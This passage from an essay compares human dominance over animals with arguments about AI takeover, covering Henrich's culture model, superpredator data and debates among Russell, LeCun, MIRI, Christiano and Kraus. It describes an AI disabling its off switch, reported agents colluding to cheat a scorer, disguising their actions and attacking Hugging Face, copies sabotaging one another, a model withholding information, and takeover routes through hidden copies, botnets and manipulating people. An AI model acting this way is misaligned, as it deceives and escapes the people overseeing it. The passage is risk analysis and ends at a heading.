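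Whole societies can lose knowledge too. An epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older Inuit in the far northwest of Greenland, and the survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks, bows and arrows, or the spears they had used for fishing. They went without these tools for about 40 years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them how to make them again. The survivors were presumably as intelligent as their parents and had seen kayaks in use, but could not work out how to build one.

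Tasmania is Henrich's best-known and most disputed case. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia roughly 10,000 years ago, leaving a population of a few thousand. Over the following millennia, bone tools disappeared from the archaeological record and people stopped eating fish. Henrich thinks the population was too small to preserve difficult skills. Other researchers reply that the Tasmanians may have had good reasons to give up fishing, such as richer food from seals and shellfish. They also argue that population size poorly predicts how complex a society's tools are.

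In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding takes a similar view to Henrich's as part of an argument about AI. He points out that chimpanzees use tools but don't build on their ancestors' inventions, and that an isolated human brain doesn't achieve much. He also writes that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans, citing tests in which they recalled the positions of numbers that had flashed on a screen. But the chimpanzees had practised far more, and people who trained on the task did about as well, which weakens the example.

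### A threshold for intelligence

An obvious reply to Henrich is that the capacity for culture is itself a form of intelligence. A chimpanzee that grows up in a human home learns some human habits but doesn't learn to talk or read. Esther Herrmann and her colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on tasks involving space, quantities, and cause and effect, but they scored roughly twice as high on social tasks, such as copying a solution or understanding what someone was pointing at. Since intelligence includes the ability to learn, this is a difference in intelligence, though a specialised one.

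Both sides can be right if intelligence brings little power up to some threshold and a great deal beyond it. Henrich published a model in 2004 that shows how this could happen. In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. A typical copy falls short of the original by an amount α. The copies vary by an amount β, so a few people do better than the person they copied. In a group of *N* people, the average skill changes in each generation by

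−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

A larger group is more likely to include someone who improves on the original, and the next generation then copies that person. The skill grows if *N* is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577) and declines otherwise.

Suppose α is seven times β. The group then needs about 616 people to improve a skill, so a group of 400 gradually loses it. If people learn slightly better and α falls to six times β, the group needs only about 227 people, so a group of 400 improves the skill in every generation. Over a hundred generations, this small improvement in copying makes a very large difference to what the group knows.

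The model assumes that everyone can identify and learn from the best person, and that a skill can improve forever. It also treats group size as fixed. In reality, better skills feed more people, and larger groups improve their skills faster. That feedback could explain why human power grew slowly for hundreds of thousands of years and then quickly.

Below the threshold, a small increase in intelligence brings only ordinary benefits, such as the modestly better survival of large-brained female guppies. A slightly smarter hen would still be far below the threshold. She couldn't talk or make tools, and most of what she learned about foxes would be lost when she died.

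Some animals can pass on skills they could not invent. In 2024, Edwin van Leeuwen and his colleagues reported that, in three months, none of 66 chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary worked out how to get food from a puzzle box. After the team trained two of them, 14 others learned the skill. Bumblebees have also learned a two-step puzzle from trained companions. Humans may therefore differ from other animals less in whether they learn from each other than in how much knowledge they can accumulate.

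Crossing the threshold may require more than a certain kind of mind. Killer whales learn hunting methods from each other, but they can't light a fire under water or hold a spear. One reply to the LessWrong post suggests that luck and climate may also have mattered. Luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because after the last ice age people in several parts of the world took up farming independently within a few thousand years of each other. Biologists can't test how much each factor contributed, because no other lineage has crossed the threshold.

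### Humans as predators

Humans kill some animals at far higher rates than any other predator does. For Darimont, Fox and colleagues (2015), *The Unique Ecology of Human Predators*, researchers collected 2,125 estimates of the share of a population that predators kill in a year. They compared the adult prey that humans take with what other predators take:

| Prey | Human kill rate compared with other predators' |
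|---|---|
| Plant-eaters on land | About the same |
| Large carnivores | About 9 times as high |
| Fish | About 14 times as high |

Humans take a median of 14% of the total weight of adult prey in the sea each year, while other predators take about 1%, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Modern Humans Have Become Superpredators*. Killing adults does particular harm because only adults breed. The estimates come from populations that people exploit and monitor, so they don't describe the average wild animal.

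Hunters take 3.7 times as large a share of carnivores as of plant-eaters, which is the figure most relevant to dominance. Other large carnivores are killed mostly by rivals, but people hunt them for trophies or to remove competitors, according to Raincoast's *The human super predator revealed*. This reverses the relationship at Olduvai, where leopards ate *Homo habilis*.

Many animals seem to fear people more than they fear lions. Zanette, Frizzelle and colleagues (2023), in *Fear of the human "super predator" pervades the South African savanna*, played recordings to wild mammals in and around Kruger National Park. Animals were twice as likely to run from human voices as from the sounds of lions, and they left waterholes in 40% less time, according to Western University (2023). Of the 19 species tested, 18, including elephants, rhinos and leopards, ran more often or fled faster from the human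 voices. *Fear of the human 'super predator' in native marsupials and introduced deer* reports that experiments elsewhere found a similar difference between fear of humans and fear of predators such as wolves, bears and cougars.

The recordings measure how animals react, not how dangerous people are to them. Animals in a park may know lions well enough to judge when they are hunting, and may flee from people because people are less predictable. Still, the leopards' reaction is striking, because leopards once ate hominins.

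Fear is one of the few defences that prey have developed against humans. In the BBC's *Super-predatory humans* (2012), the biologist Geerat Vermeij describes how prey usually respond to better predators. Some grow too large to attack, and others evolve shells. When predators learn to drill through the shells, some prey become toxic. Squid and octopuses replaced armoured relatives because they were faster and more aggressive, or had venom.

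Vermeij argued that such defences fail against people. Large size attracts hunters, who want the most meat from each kill, and a shell doesn't protect an animal from someone with a hammer. Human weapons also improve much faster than bodies evolve. An elephant generation lasts about 25 years, so only about 20 generations have passed since guns became common in warfare, and far fewer since hunters had accurate rifles. In arms races between other animals, both sides improve by natural selection, whereas humans improve by learning, and one successful design can spread across the world within an elephant's lifetime.

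Prey may still survive by becoming less desirable. During Mozambique's civil war, from 1977 to 1992, nine tenths of the elephants in Gorongosa National Park died, most of them killed by soldiers for meat and ivory. The share of females born without tusks rose from about 18% to about 50%. Tuskless elephants had less to attract ivory hunters, but they were still no match for them.

### Emus, rats and mosquitoes

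In November 1932 the Australian army sent a major and two soldiers with two machine guns to Western Australia, where about 20,000 emus were damaging wheat crops. In Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a sceptical talk about AI, Maciej Cegłowski jokes that the emus used guerrilla tactics and won. The birds did scatter into small groups when the shooting began, and they could outrun a truck on rough ground. The guns sometimes jammed. By the time the army withdrew in December, the major claimed 986 confirmed kills, about 5% of the emus, at exactly ten rounds per bird. He also claimed that 2,500 more had died of their wounds.

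A bounty was far more effective. In six months of 1934, the government paid local people for killing 57,034 emus, about 58 times the number of confirmed kills two years earlier. The hunters were no more intelligent than the soldiers, but there were many more of them, they knew the land, and each earned money for every bird, much as each whelk that attacked a lobster got a meal. Human dominance over the emus depended on paying enough people to hunt them.

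The bounty reduced the damage but did not eliminate the species. Australia still has several hundred thousand emus, and farmers rely on long fences to keep them out. On King Island and Kangaroo Island, which the birds could not leave, settlers wiped out the local dwarf emus within a few decades of arriving in the early nineteenth century.

Rats are harder to control because they breed quickly. They can have young at two or three months old, so dozens of generations may pass while an elephant matures. Farmers began using the poison warfarin around 1950, and by 1958 rats in Scotland had evolved resistance to it. People have removed rats from many islands, including South Georgia in the South Atlantic, where helicopters dropped about 300 tonnes of poisoned bait. No large city has eliminated its rats, because survivors soon refill the empty territory.

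Mosquitoes have far smaller brains than rats, but they spread malaria, which still kills around 600,000 people a year. An enormous campaign had cleared Brazil of the mosquito that carries yellow fever by 1958, but the mosquito returned from neighbouring countries within about ten years. Many mosquitoes had also evolved resistance to DDT, the main insecticide. Humans know how to wipe out a mosquito population, but they have to keep paying for the work and persuade neighbouring countries to do it too.

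## How the human example is used in arguments about AI

Gorillas are much stronger than people, yet they survive only where people leave them enough forest and keep poachers away. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that humans owe their dominance to abilities that other animals' brains lack. He argued that if machines surpassed human brains in general intelligence, humanity's fate would depend on the machines, as the gorillas' fate now depends on humans. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the *gorilla problem* and, according to The Next Web, asks whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines.

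A farmer who clears forest for crops can harm gorillas without hating them or even thinking about them. Russell writes in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) that chimpanzees and other species survive "only because we deign to allow it". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from AI, go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They predict that a *superintelligence*, an AI better than every human at almost every mental task, would kill everyone, probably as a side effect of pursuing some other aim.

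This argument requires that the abilities that gave humans their power, such as planning, inventing weapons and doing science, would also bring power to a machine that had more of them. It doesn't require that smarter animals usually win. A slightly smarter hen has none of these abilities, so her failure to defeat a fox is not evidence against the argument.

Bostrom also points out that humans, unlike gorillas, have the advantage of making the first move. People decide how to build and train an AI, whereas gorillas had no say in how humans evolved.

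### Three separate claims

The prediction of an AI takeover combines three claims:

1. A sufficiently capable AI could take control.
2. It would want to.
3. It would succeed against the people, and perhaps the other AI systems, that tried to stop it.

The human example mainly supports the first claim, because it shows that one kind of mind can gain control over others. It provides less evidence about the second, since human motives came from evolution, and little about the third, because gorillas never saw the threat coming or prepared for it.

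The chance of a takeover is the chance that an AI could take control, multiplied by the chance that such an AI would want to and the chance that it would succeed if it tried. Someone who puts these at 90%, 50% and 50% gets an overall chance of about 23%. These figures are invented, but they show why two people who agree on what the gorilla comparison shows can disagree about the danger.

*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, divides Yudkowsky and Soares's case in a similar way. The reviewer accepts that a superintelligence with long-term goals could destroy humanity, but is unsure whether people could shape those goals. She also thinks the book barely defends its important assumption that nobody could build a superintelligence that just answers questions honestly and has no long-term goals.

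### Could an AI take control?

In the Idle Words talk that mentions the emus, Maciej Cegłowski doubted that intelligence gives anyone much control over an unwilling creature. He said that the physicist Stephen Hawking could not persuade his cat to get into a carrier, however well he understood cats. Hawking was severely disabled, but Cegłowski thought the comparison fair because an AI on a server would have no body either. Albert Einstein could have tried to push a cat into the carrier, but he would have been relying on strength rather than intelligence, and he might still have failed.

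MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) answers that an internet connection is enough. An AI could trade shares, send emails and hire people, so it could pay someone to put the cat in the carrier. People are also easier to influence than cats, because an AI could persuade or blackmail them with words alone. Even Einstein would not have needed force, given time to train the cat with rewards.

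An AI without a body could still be dangerous, because language makes people easier to manipulate. But language also helps people organise against a threat. Gorillas can't read a warning, pass a law or agree to cut the power to a data centre, which weakens the comparison between them and humans.

MIRI responds to the emu example by arguing that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent and adaptable side. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. The bounty on emus fits this pattern. But rats have adapted too, by evolving resistance to poison. The principle also applies only if the losing side gets another chance. If an AI tried to take control and failed, people would also learn from the attempt, though perhaps more slowly than the AI.

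Vinding thinks the comparison with chimpanzees exaggerates how far an AI could pull ahead. Humans went from having no symbolic language to having one, and from no cumulative technology to a great deal. He calls these *zero-to-one* differences and argues that nobody can repeat them. For example, physicists already predict the motions of the planets very accurately, so a better mind could improve their predictions only slightly. Chimpanzees can't understand human politics, but people could use physics, economics and game theory to understand a good deal about a more intelligent machine.

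He also uses chess to question the idea that all humans sit close together near the bottom of the scale of ability. A beginner has a rating of about 300, the highest rating any human has reached is 2,882, and he cites estimates that the best possible machine would reach about 3,600. By this measure, the best human is much closer to perfect play than to a beginner. But the rating formula predicts that a player 718 points behind will score only

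1/(1 + 10^(718/400)) ≈ 1.6%

of the available points, which is about one draw in every 32 games and no wins. A gap that is small compared with the range of human ability would still decide almost every game.

According to Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's advantages to include speed, memory and the ability to copy itself. The switches in a computer chip flip far faster than nerve cells fire, so a machine might think thousands of times faster than a person. At 1,000 times human speed, it would do a year's thinking in less than nine hours. It could also store far more information and copy itself within minutes.

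MIRI uses doctors to illustrate what a large memory could mean. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years has about 100,000 appointments. Britain's National Health Service deals with that many people in about 3.6 hours. An AI that learned from one year of the service's records would have the equivalent of nearly 50,000 years of a doctor's experience, though it may learn less from reading about a patient than a doctor learns from treating one.

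Exact copying could also make knowledge easier to accumulate. Small groups lose skills in Henrich's model because people copy imperfectly. Software can be copied exactly, so a skill could improve in a group of any size, as long as some copies of an AI tried new methods and the rest adopted the ones that worked. An AI could also start with the knowledge humans have already written down.

Vinding is right that the gap between humans and a superintelligence would differ in kind from the one between humans and chimpanzees, because both sides would have language and science. But one side can win easily even when both have them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a war against a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. One weakness of this comparison is that a modern army already has tanks and fuel as well as better knowledge, while an AI would first have to build such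 things, seize them or persuade people to supply them. Kraus doubts that it could invent and produce new weapons as quickly as Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

Vinding's argument counts most against the prediction that a single machine will suddenly leap far ahead of everyone else. He does not think it justifies complacency about AI.

### Would it want to?

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Intelligence, like horns, can help an animal get what it wants, but it doesn't determine what the animal wants. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured it, but AI systems did not evolve that way. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, but they live mostly alone and the females do not seek dominance. Male orangutans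 and elephants do fight over females, so LeCun and Zador suspect that the drive to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

These examples concern rank within a species, which is different from power over another species. People cleared the orangutans' forests to get timber and palm oil, not to gain rank over orangutans.

The writer Karl von Wendt makes a similar point in reply to a later version of LeCun's argument. He argues that an AI could seek control without an instinct to dominate, because control is useful for almost any goal. If its goal conflicted with what people wanted, it would have a reason to seek power over them. Von Wendt thinks LeCun simply assumes that no such conflict will arise.

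Researchers use the term *instrumental convergence* for the idea that agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same means, such as money or staying switched on. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces an online exchange in which Russell presented this idea to LeCun and Zador. He imagined a robot that gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person nearby may switch it off, and the robot has a button that would disable that person first.

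Let the reward be 1 and the chance that the person switches the robot off be *p*. The robot can expect a reward of 1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. It should therefore press the button however small *p* is, even though it has no hatred, ambition or survival instinct.

Zador replied that people might retaliate, and LeCun that only very stupid designers would leave out safeguards. Let *q* be the chance that people stop the robot after it attacks, and let *c* be a penalty the designers set for harming anyone. The robot now gains by pressing the button only if

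*p* > *q* + *c*

Suppose there is no penalty, *p* is 5% and *q* is 20%. The robot can expect 0.95 if it leaves the person alone and 0.80 if it attacks, so it does not attack. But if a more capable robot reduces *q* to 2%, it can expect 0.98 from attacking, so it attacks. The risk of retaliation therefore deters a robot only if people have a good chance of stopping it.

A penalty of 1 would always prevent the attack, but only if the designers had thought of every harmful alternative. Otherwise the robot might lock the person out of the room. Zador suggested that an extremely powerful robot could protect its off switch with a force field instead of killing anyone. Russell answered that a machine nobody can switch off is also something to avoid.

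LeCun expected designers to add new safeguards as problems appeared. Facebook, where he worked, had already stopped choosing content to maximise clicks. Russell took the change as support for his own view, because Facebook had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. The example supports both views, since capable engineers can choose a bad objective and can also correct it, at least when the system does not resist.

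LeCun also pointed out that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. This argument holds for a task with a clear end, but not for an open-ended one such as making as much money as possible. Cegłowski made a related point using the example of a brilliant roommate who did little except play video games. MIRI accepts that people might be able to build AI systems with similarly limited ambitions, but expects commercial pressure to favour systems that do more.

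Russell has proposed designing machines that are uncertain about what people want. Suppose a robot estimates that a plan has an 80% chance of being worth 1 to its owner and a 20% chance of being worth −2. If the robot disables its off switch and carries out the plan, the expected value is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. If it leaves the switch alone and the owner stops the plan only when it is harmful, the expected value is 0.8. A robot designed to maximise value to its owner therefore has a reason to let the owner switch it off. The calculation assumes that the owner can recognise a harmful plan, which becomes harder if the robot understands much more than the owner does.

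Russell's example shows that an agent can have a reason to seek power without any instinct for it, but not how likely a real AI is to seek power, because Russell gave his robot a button that works perfectly and has no downside to pressing. The AI researcher Alex Turner makes a similar criticism on his website, TurnTrout. He thinks both sides should have debated how likely it is that seeking power is an AI's best strategy, or that an AI would learn to seek it.

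### Would it succeed?

Patel thinks power comes mainly from the authority and trust needed to get many people to work together. An American president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the government as legitimate. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain had many people like him, which helped it build an empire. Patel therefore doubts that AI systems will gain much power simply by getting better at tasks such as coding. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary commerce, and thinks this is more likely than one AI outwitting the world.

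A comment on the essay replies that an AI need not act alone, because thousands of nearly identical copies could pursue the same goals together. If Britain needed many engineers like Trevithick, an AI could supply their equivalent by copying itself onto more computers. If the copies shared a goal, they would also have less reason to free-ride than cattle facing lions, but copies working for rival firms might not share one.

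An AI might also use people's authority. Paul Christiano, who previously led OpenAI's research on making AI systems do what people intend, thinks an AI could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting aims against each other. According to Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, if a government tried to shut down an AI, the public might not know whether to blame the AI, the technology companies or the government.

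Even Patel's automated firms could leave people without control. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Christiano imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI "employees". People might later be unable to reverse this, because almost everyone doing anything would be an AI that did not want them to. Von Wendt similarly suggests that an AI could be so useful that people would willingly hand it power. Patel's argument therefore gives good reason to doubt that one scheming machine will seize power overnight, but weaker reason to expect that humans will stay in charge.

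Kraus gives other reasons why a takeover might fail. AI companies could monitor their systems for signs of hostility and make it harder for an AI to steal a copy of itself. Laboratories could tighten their security so that an AI could not obtain a dangerous virus. By the time a superintelligence exists, there might also be billions of other capable AI systems, some of which could help people stop it.

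LeCun claims that a machine built only to stop a hostile superintelligence would always beat it if the two had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones. Specialised machines often do win at a fixed task such as chess, but a hostile AI could change its methods. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the other AI systems to work together and exclude humans, because nobody would know how to keep them on the human side. Kraus replies that people may not need perfect control over these systems to prevent that.

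The reviewer in The Argument doubts that people would carry out even a good plan. She compares humans trying to contain a superintelligence to five-year-olds planning to take biscuits, whose parents notice clues the children don't know they have left. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, similarly compares them to a young child supervising a tough adult. He adds that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). But apart from humans, more intelligent species rarely control less intelligent ones either, because most species don't control each other at all.

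The comparisons with children and gorillas leave out most of the defences Kraus describes. Gorillas did not monitor early humans, restrict their tools or train other humans to guard them. People could do the equivalent with AI, so the third claim depends on how well those defences work and whether people put them in place in time.

### Concern that does not rest on the analogy

According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Christiano warned in November 2026 of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and called it "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. He meant that AI systems would pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. In an interview published the same month (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026), he put the risk over the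 next year closer to 10% than to 1%. These figures are one expert's judgement, and other experts may reasonably give very different ones.

Christiano uses the comparison with human power to explain what he means by a takeover, not to show that one is likely. One of his main reasons for thinking a takeover is likely is the way developers train AI. He helped invent *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. According to Field, he is concerned that the method rewards a system for getting a high score, which is not the same as teaching it to help people.

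Suppose a person rating two answers can't tell a correct one from a wrong but convincing one. If the two seem equally convincing, they get the same score, and training doesn't favour the correct one. If the wrong answer seems more convincing, training favours it. A more capable system may find more ways to earn a high score without doing what people wanted, and its mistakes may be harder to spot.

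This is more direct evidence about what an AI might want than anything in the history of apes, because it concerns how people make AI systems. Researchers can also test it by checking whether a system cheats when cheating raises its score. But a system that cheats to pass a test may have no goals beyond the test. To take over, it would also need broader goals, the ability to pursue them, and a way to get past the people trying to stop it.

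## Put the same questions to AI systems

An AI system doesn't grow up, lay eggs or starve in winter, so the limits on a clever animal may not apply to it. It does need electricity, chips and buildings, all of which people currently supply.

### Someone else pays for the energy

A hen has to fuel her brain with what she eats. AI uses far more energy than a brain does. An H100, a chip that many companies use for AI, draws up to 700 watts, about 48 times the 14.6 watts that Aiello gives for a man's brain. Meta reported that its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, took about 31 million hours of computing on these chips to train. Running the chips at full power for that many hours would take about as much energy as 2,100 human brains use in 80 years.

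Developers pay to train a model only once, however many copies they run. If training costs $1 billion and 100 million people use the model, the training cost is $10 per user. Every hen, by contrast, has to grow her own brain. Each copy of a model still uses energy whenever it runs, and companies often choose a smaller model for easy work, much as an armoured animal can manage with a smaller brain.

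Customers and investors pay because they expect AI to be useful. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent roughly $400 billion on capital investments in 2025, much of it on data centres for AI, and early in 2026 they announced plans to spend about $650 billion that year. An animal that uses more energy than it takes in soon dies, but an AI company can lose money for years if investors remain confident in it. If they lost confidence, companies would build fewer large models, though the existing ones would remain.

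### Copying is quick, but people decide when to train the next model

A trained model is a file of numbers, called *weights*, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run another copy. A model twice as large takes about twice as long to copy, but that still means only minutes or hours. AI therefore isn't limited by slow reproduction, as large-brained mammals are.

Large numbers don't amount to power, however. Chickens are abundant because people want them, and most copies of an AI model run for the same reason. People also decide when to produce the next generation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on such choices. Dario Amodei heads the AI company Anthropic, which delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*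 (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him explaining that the company wanted better security for the model's weights and better *alignment*, meaning a closer match between what a model does and what people intend. No incident had prompted the delay. OpenAI had already slowed its development that summer after its AI systems attacked another company during a test, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

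People may not keep this control. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors. If AI came to do nearly all of that work, people might approve each new model without understanding it.

AI companies also face a collective action problem, like cattle that would each benefit if another fought the lions. A company that leads its rivals by three months loses half its lead by waiting six weeks, while everyone shares the gain in safety. Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, and proposes legislation that would limit how fast AI may improve itself. Such a law would enforce cooperation among AI companies, as beatings and fines do in Turkana raiding parties, but companies in other countries could ignore it.

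### Copies of one model can have different aims

Copies of a model resemble clones, but Hamilton's rule describes animals that natural selection has shaped to spread their genes. Among clones, whose relatedness is 1, the rule favours any sacrifice that helps the others more than it harms the helper, so a cloned herd of 200 would attack its lions. Developers train a model to do tasks, and what each copy then tries to do depends largely on its instructions, so two copies can work for rival firms, as identical twins can.

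Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment that gave three copies of one model conflicting instructions. Each had to rewrite the same software in a different programming language, with no indication at first that the others existed. Every model tested soon treated its copies as saboteurs, shutting down their programs and sometimes locking them out. Two older models mostly ended the conflict by force or never settled it. Mythos 5, a newer model, reached a truce in 98% of 120 trials, although in some of those one copy first locked the others out.

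Copies with the same instructions can also fail to cooperate. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, gave ten copies of a model 20 rounds to complete as many tasks as possible between them. Each task required four pieces of information, most of which other copies held, and sharing a piece cost nothing. A simple program that always asked for what it needed and always shared what it had completed 204 tasks. The researchers compared eight models with this program. They then repeated the experiment with software that sent every request automatically, and again with software that answered every request automatically. These are four of the results, as shares of the simple program's score:

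| Model | Normal version | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

OpenAI's o3 was able to do the tasks, since it did well when the software shared information on its behalf. It did badly when it had to share information itself, which suggests that it held information back. o3-mini's result is harder to explain. It answered about 95% of requests in the normal version but did much worse when the software sent the requests, and the extra requests may have overwhelmed it. A small bonus for sharing helped the models that withheld information. More capable models did not cooperate more, though eight models are too few to rule out a link, and all of them date from 2025.

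A year later, AI systems cooperated far better at something nobody had asked them to do. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing about 1,200 *agents*, AI systems that work through a task in many steps, and meant to keep them apart. Cotra (2026), who helped investigate the incident independently, reports in *the hugging face attack surprised me* that the agents found a way to communicate and formed teams to cheat, and that about 700 of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Some risked failing their own task so that the others could learn something, and Cotra says they "didn't free ride".

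The agents in this incident had similar tasks and a common interest in fooling the scoring system, whereas Anthropic's three copies had conflicting instructions. Shared aims seem to matter more for cooperation than shared weights. But copies of o3 failed to cooperate even when they had one stated goal, so a common instruction doesn't guarantee a common aim.

Large teams do best when they can divide the work. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 of its agents had solved one of the hardest problems in mathematics in 88 hours (TechSpot, *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest*, 2026). That equals about 100 years of continuous work by one agent. The problem was whether the equations that describe fluid flow can break down. The agents' computer-checked proof, which Live Science also covered that month, shows that they can.

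Work with many connected parts is harder to divide among agents. Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a computer game in 12 hours. With older models, larger teams got a much smaller share of their changes into the finished program because the changes conflicted. Some newer models avoided conflicts by rarely working on the same files. None of the teams made a good game, and the company concluded that its models still needed a lot of human direction for this kind of work.

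*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) reports that even pairs of models perform worse when they have to coordinate on problems that either could solve alone, but that simple changes to their instructions reduce the loss. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) found that models good at a game's basic tasks were not always good at coordinating in it. In a brief trial on the hardest setting, human players scored higher than any AI team.

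Being identical helps copies of an AI model make the same choice but hinders them when they need to make different ones. For example, two copies that meet at a narrow door will collide if both reason that the other will wait. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), copies played games without communicating. Pairs often did better than the Nash equilibrium, a standard benchmark in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone. But some models did worse than the benchmark when the two copies had to act differently, and most did worse in larger teams.

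Anthropic saw the same thing on a larger scale. Agents sharing a computer system with limited capacity sent it 2.4 million job requests in one run, and it accepted 117. People may be able to exploit this similarity, because a defence that works against one copy is likely to work against the rest.

### Defenders use AI too

Predators and prey adapt to each other over generations, but attackers and defenders in computer security can adapt within days. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that their tools gave them no new abilities. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, which left less room for error at organisations that neglected basic precautions.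 Like a prey animal's armour, those precautions protect an organisation even if it is no cleverer than the attacker.

Defenders are getting faster as well. Earlier that month, the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. Horne still warned that Britain could soon face an unprecedented rise in incidents.

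Attackers have one lasting advantage, which is that they may need to find only one flaw. If a system has 100 flaws and defenders have a 99% chance of fixing each one before an attacker finds it, the chance that they fix all 100 in time is 0.99^100, or about 37%. But a well-designed system has several layers of protection, so one flaw is often not enough to do serious damage.

People direct most of these attacks, and NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) expects AI to change their speed and scale much more than the attackers' goals. We can therefore learn something from the figures about the balance between attack and defence, but little about an AI with goals of its own. The Hugging Face incident is closer to that case. According to Defense One (2026), the company's engineers tried to use OpenAI's tools to find out how the agents had got in, but OpenAI's safeguards against misuse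 blocked them. They then used a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, argues that using friendly AI against rogue AI "came up short" in this test. One incident is weak evidence for that conclusion, especially as the engineers did find another AI to help them.

Unlike prey animals, people can also change the attacker. OpenAI said its agents' tendency to break into systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the software and standing instructions it uses for ChatGPT. But this response works only if people notice the problem, and Cotra reports that some of the agents disguised what they were doing. They were trying to fool the scoring software, but the same tricks could mislead a person checking the records.

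### Starting with what people have written

Human intelligence brought great power only after groups could preserve and improve what they knew. AI models start past that point because developers train them on a large part of what people have written down, so they don't have to rediscover farming or physics. The computer-checked proof about fluid flow shows that AI can also add to this knowledge.

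Many practical skills are not written down. A model that has read every chipmaking manual may still lack the judgement of an engineer who has spent years keeping the machines running. Robots could learn some of these skills through practice, but they would need access to the factories.

A model's weights usually stay the same while people use it, so a copy can lose what it learned when its task ends unless it leaves a record. The agents in the Hugging Face incident left records, and some of their projects continued after the agents that began them had finished, which is a small version of cumulative culture. Groups of agents can also fail to use what their members know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between options. The facts all four shared favoured the wrong option, and the facts favouring the right one were divided among them. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about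 85% of the time and groups of other models 17–36%, though a single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

### What AI still needs people for

Wild animals find food, heal and raise their young without human help, but AI relies on people to run power stations, build data centres and make chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced chips, and it depends on machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML, and on materials from many other countries.

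The hardware also breaks. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 chips, faults and other unexpected problems interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Software handled nearly all the interruptions automatically, but people still had to replace the broken parts.

An AI could get this work done without robots if it could pay, persuade or deceive people into doing it. If Patel is right that power comes from authority and trust, the AI would depend mainly on people's willingness to cooperate. In one route Cotra describes, agents could set up hidden copies of themselves inside an AI company, which would keep supplying computers and handing over more of its work. Governments and armies might later rely on the same systems. In August 2026, Cotra thought that leading agents would probably be able to set up such hidden copies within six months. Amodei feared in September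 that within 6–12 months a group of agents could take over the internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers. Those computers would still need electricity and repairs.

An AI that needed people would have a reason to keep some of them alive, but not to leave them in charge. Poultry farmers depend on their chickens for a living and still decide when the birds die. People can also come to depend on AI, and the more that hospitals, banks and power companies rely on it, the more harm people would do to themselves by switching it off.

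### An AI fox in the woods

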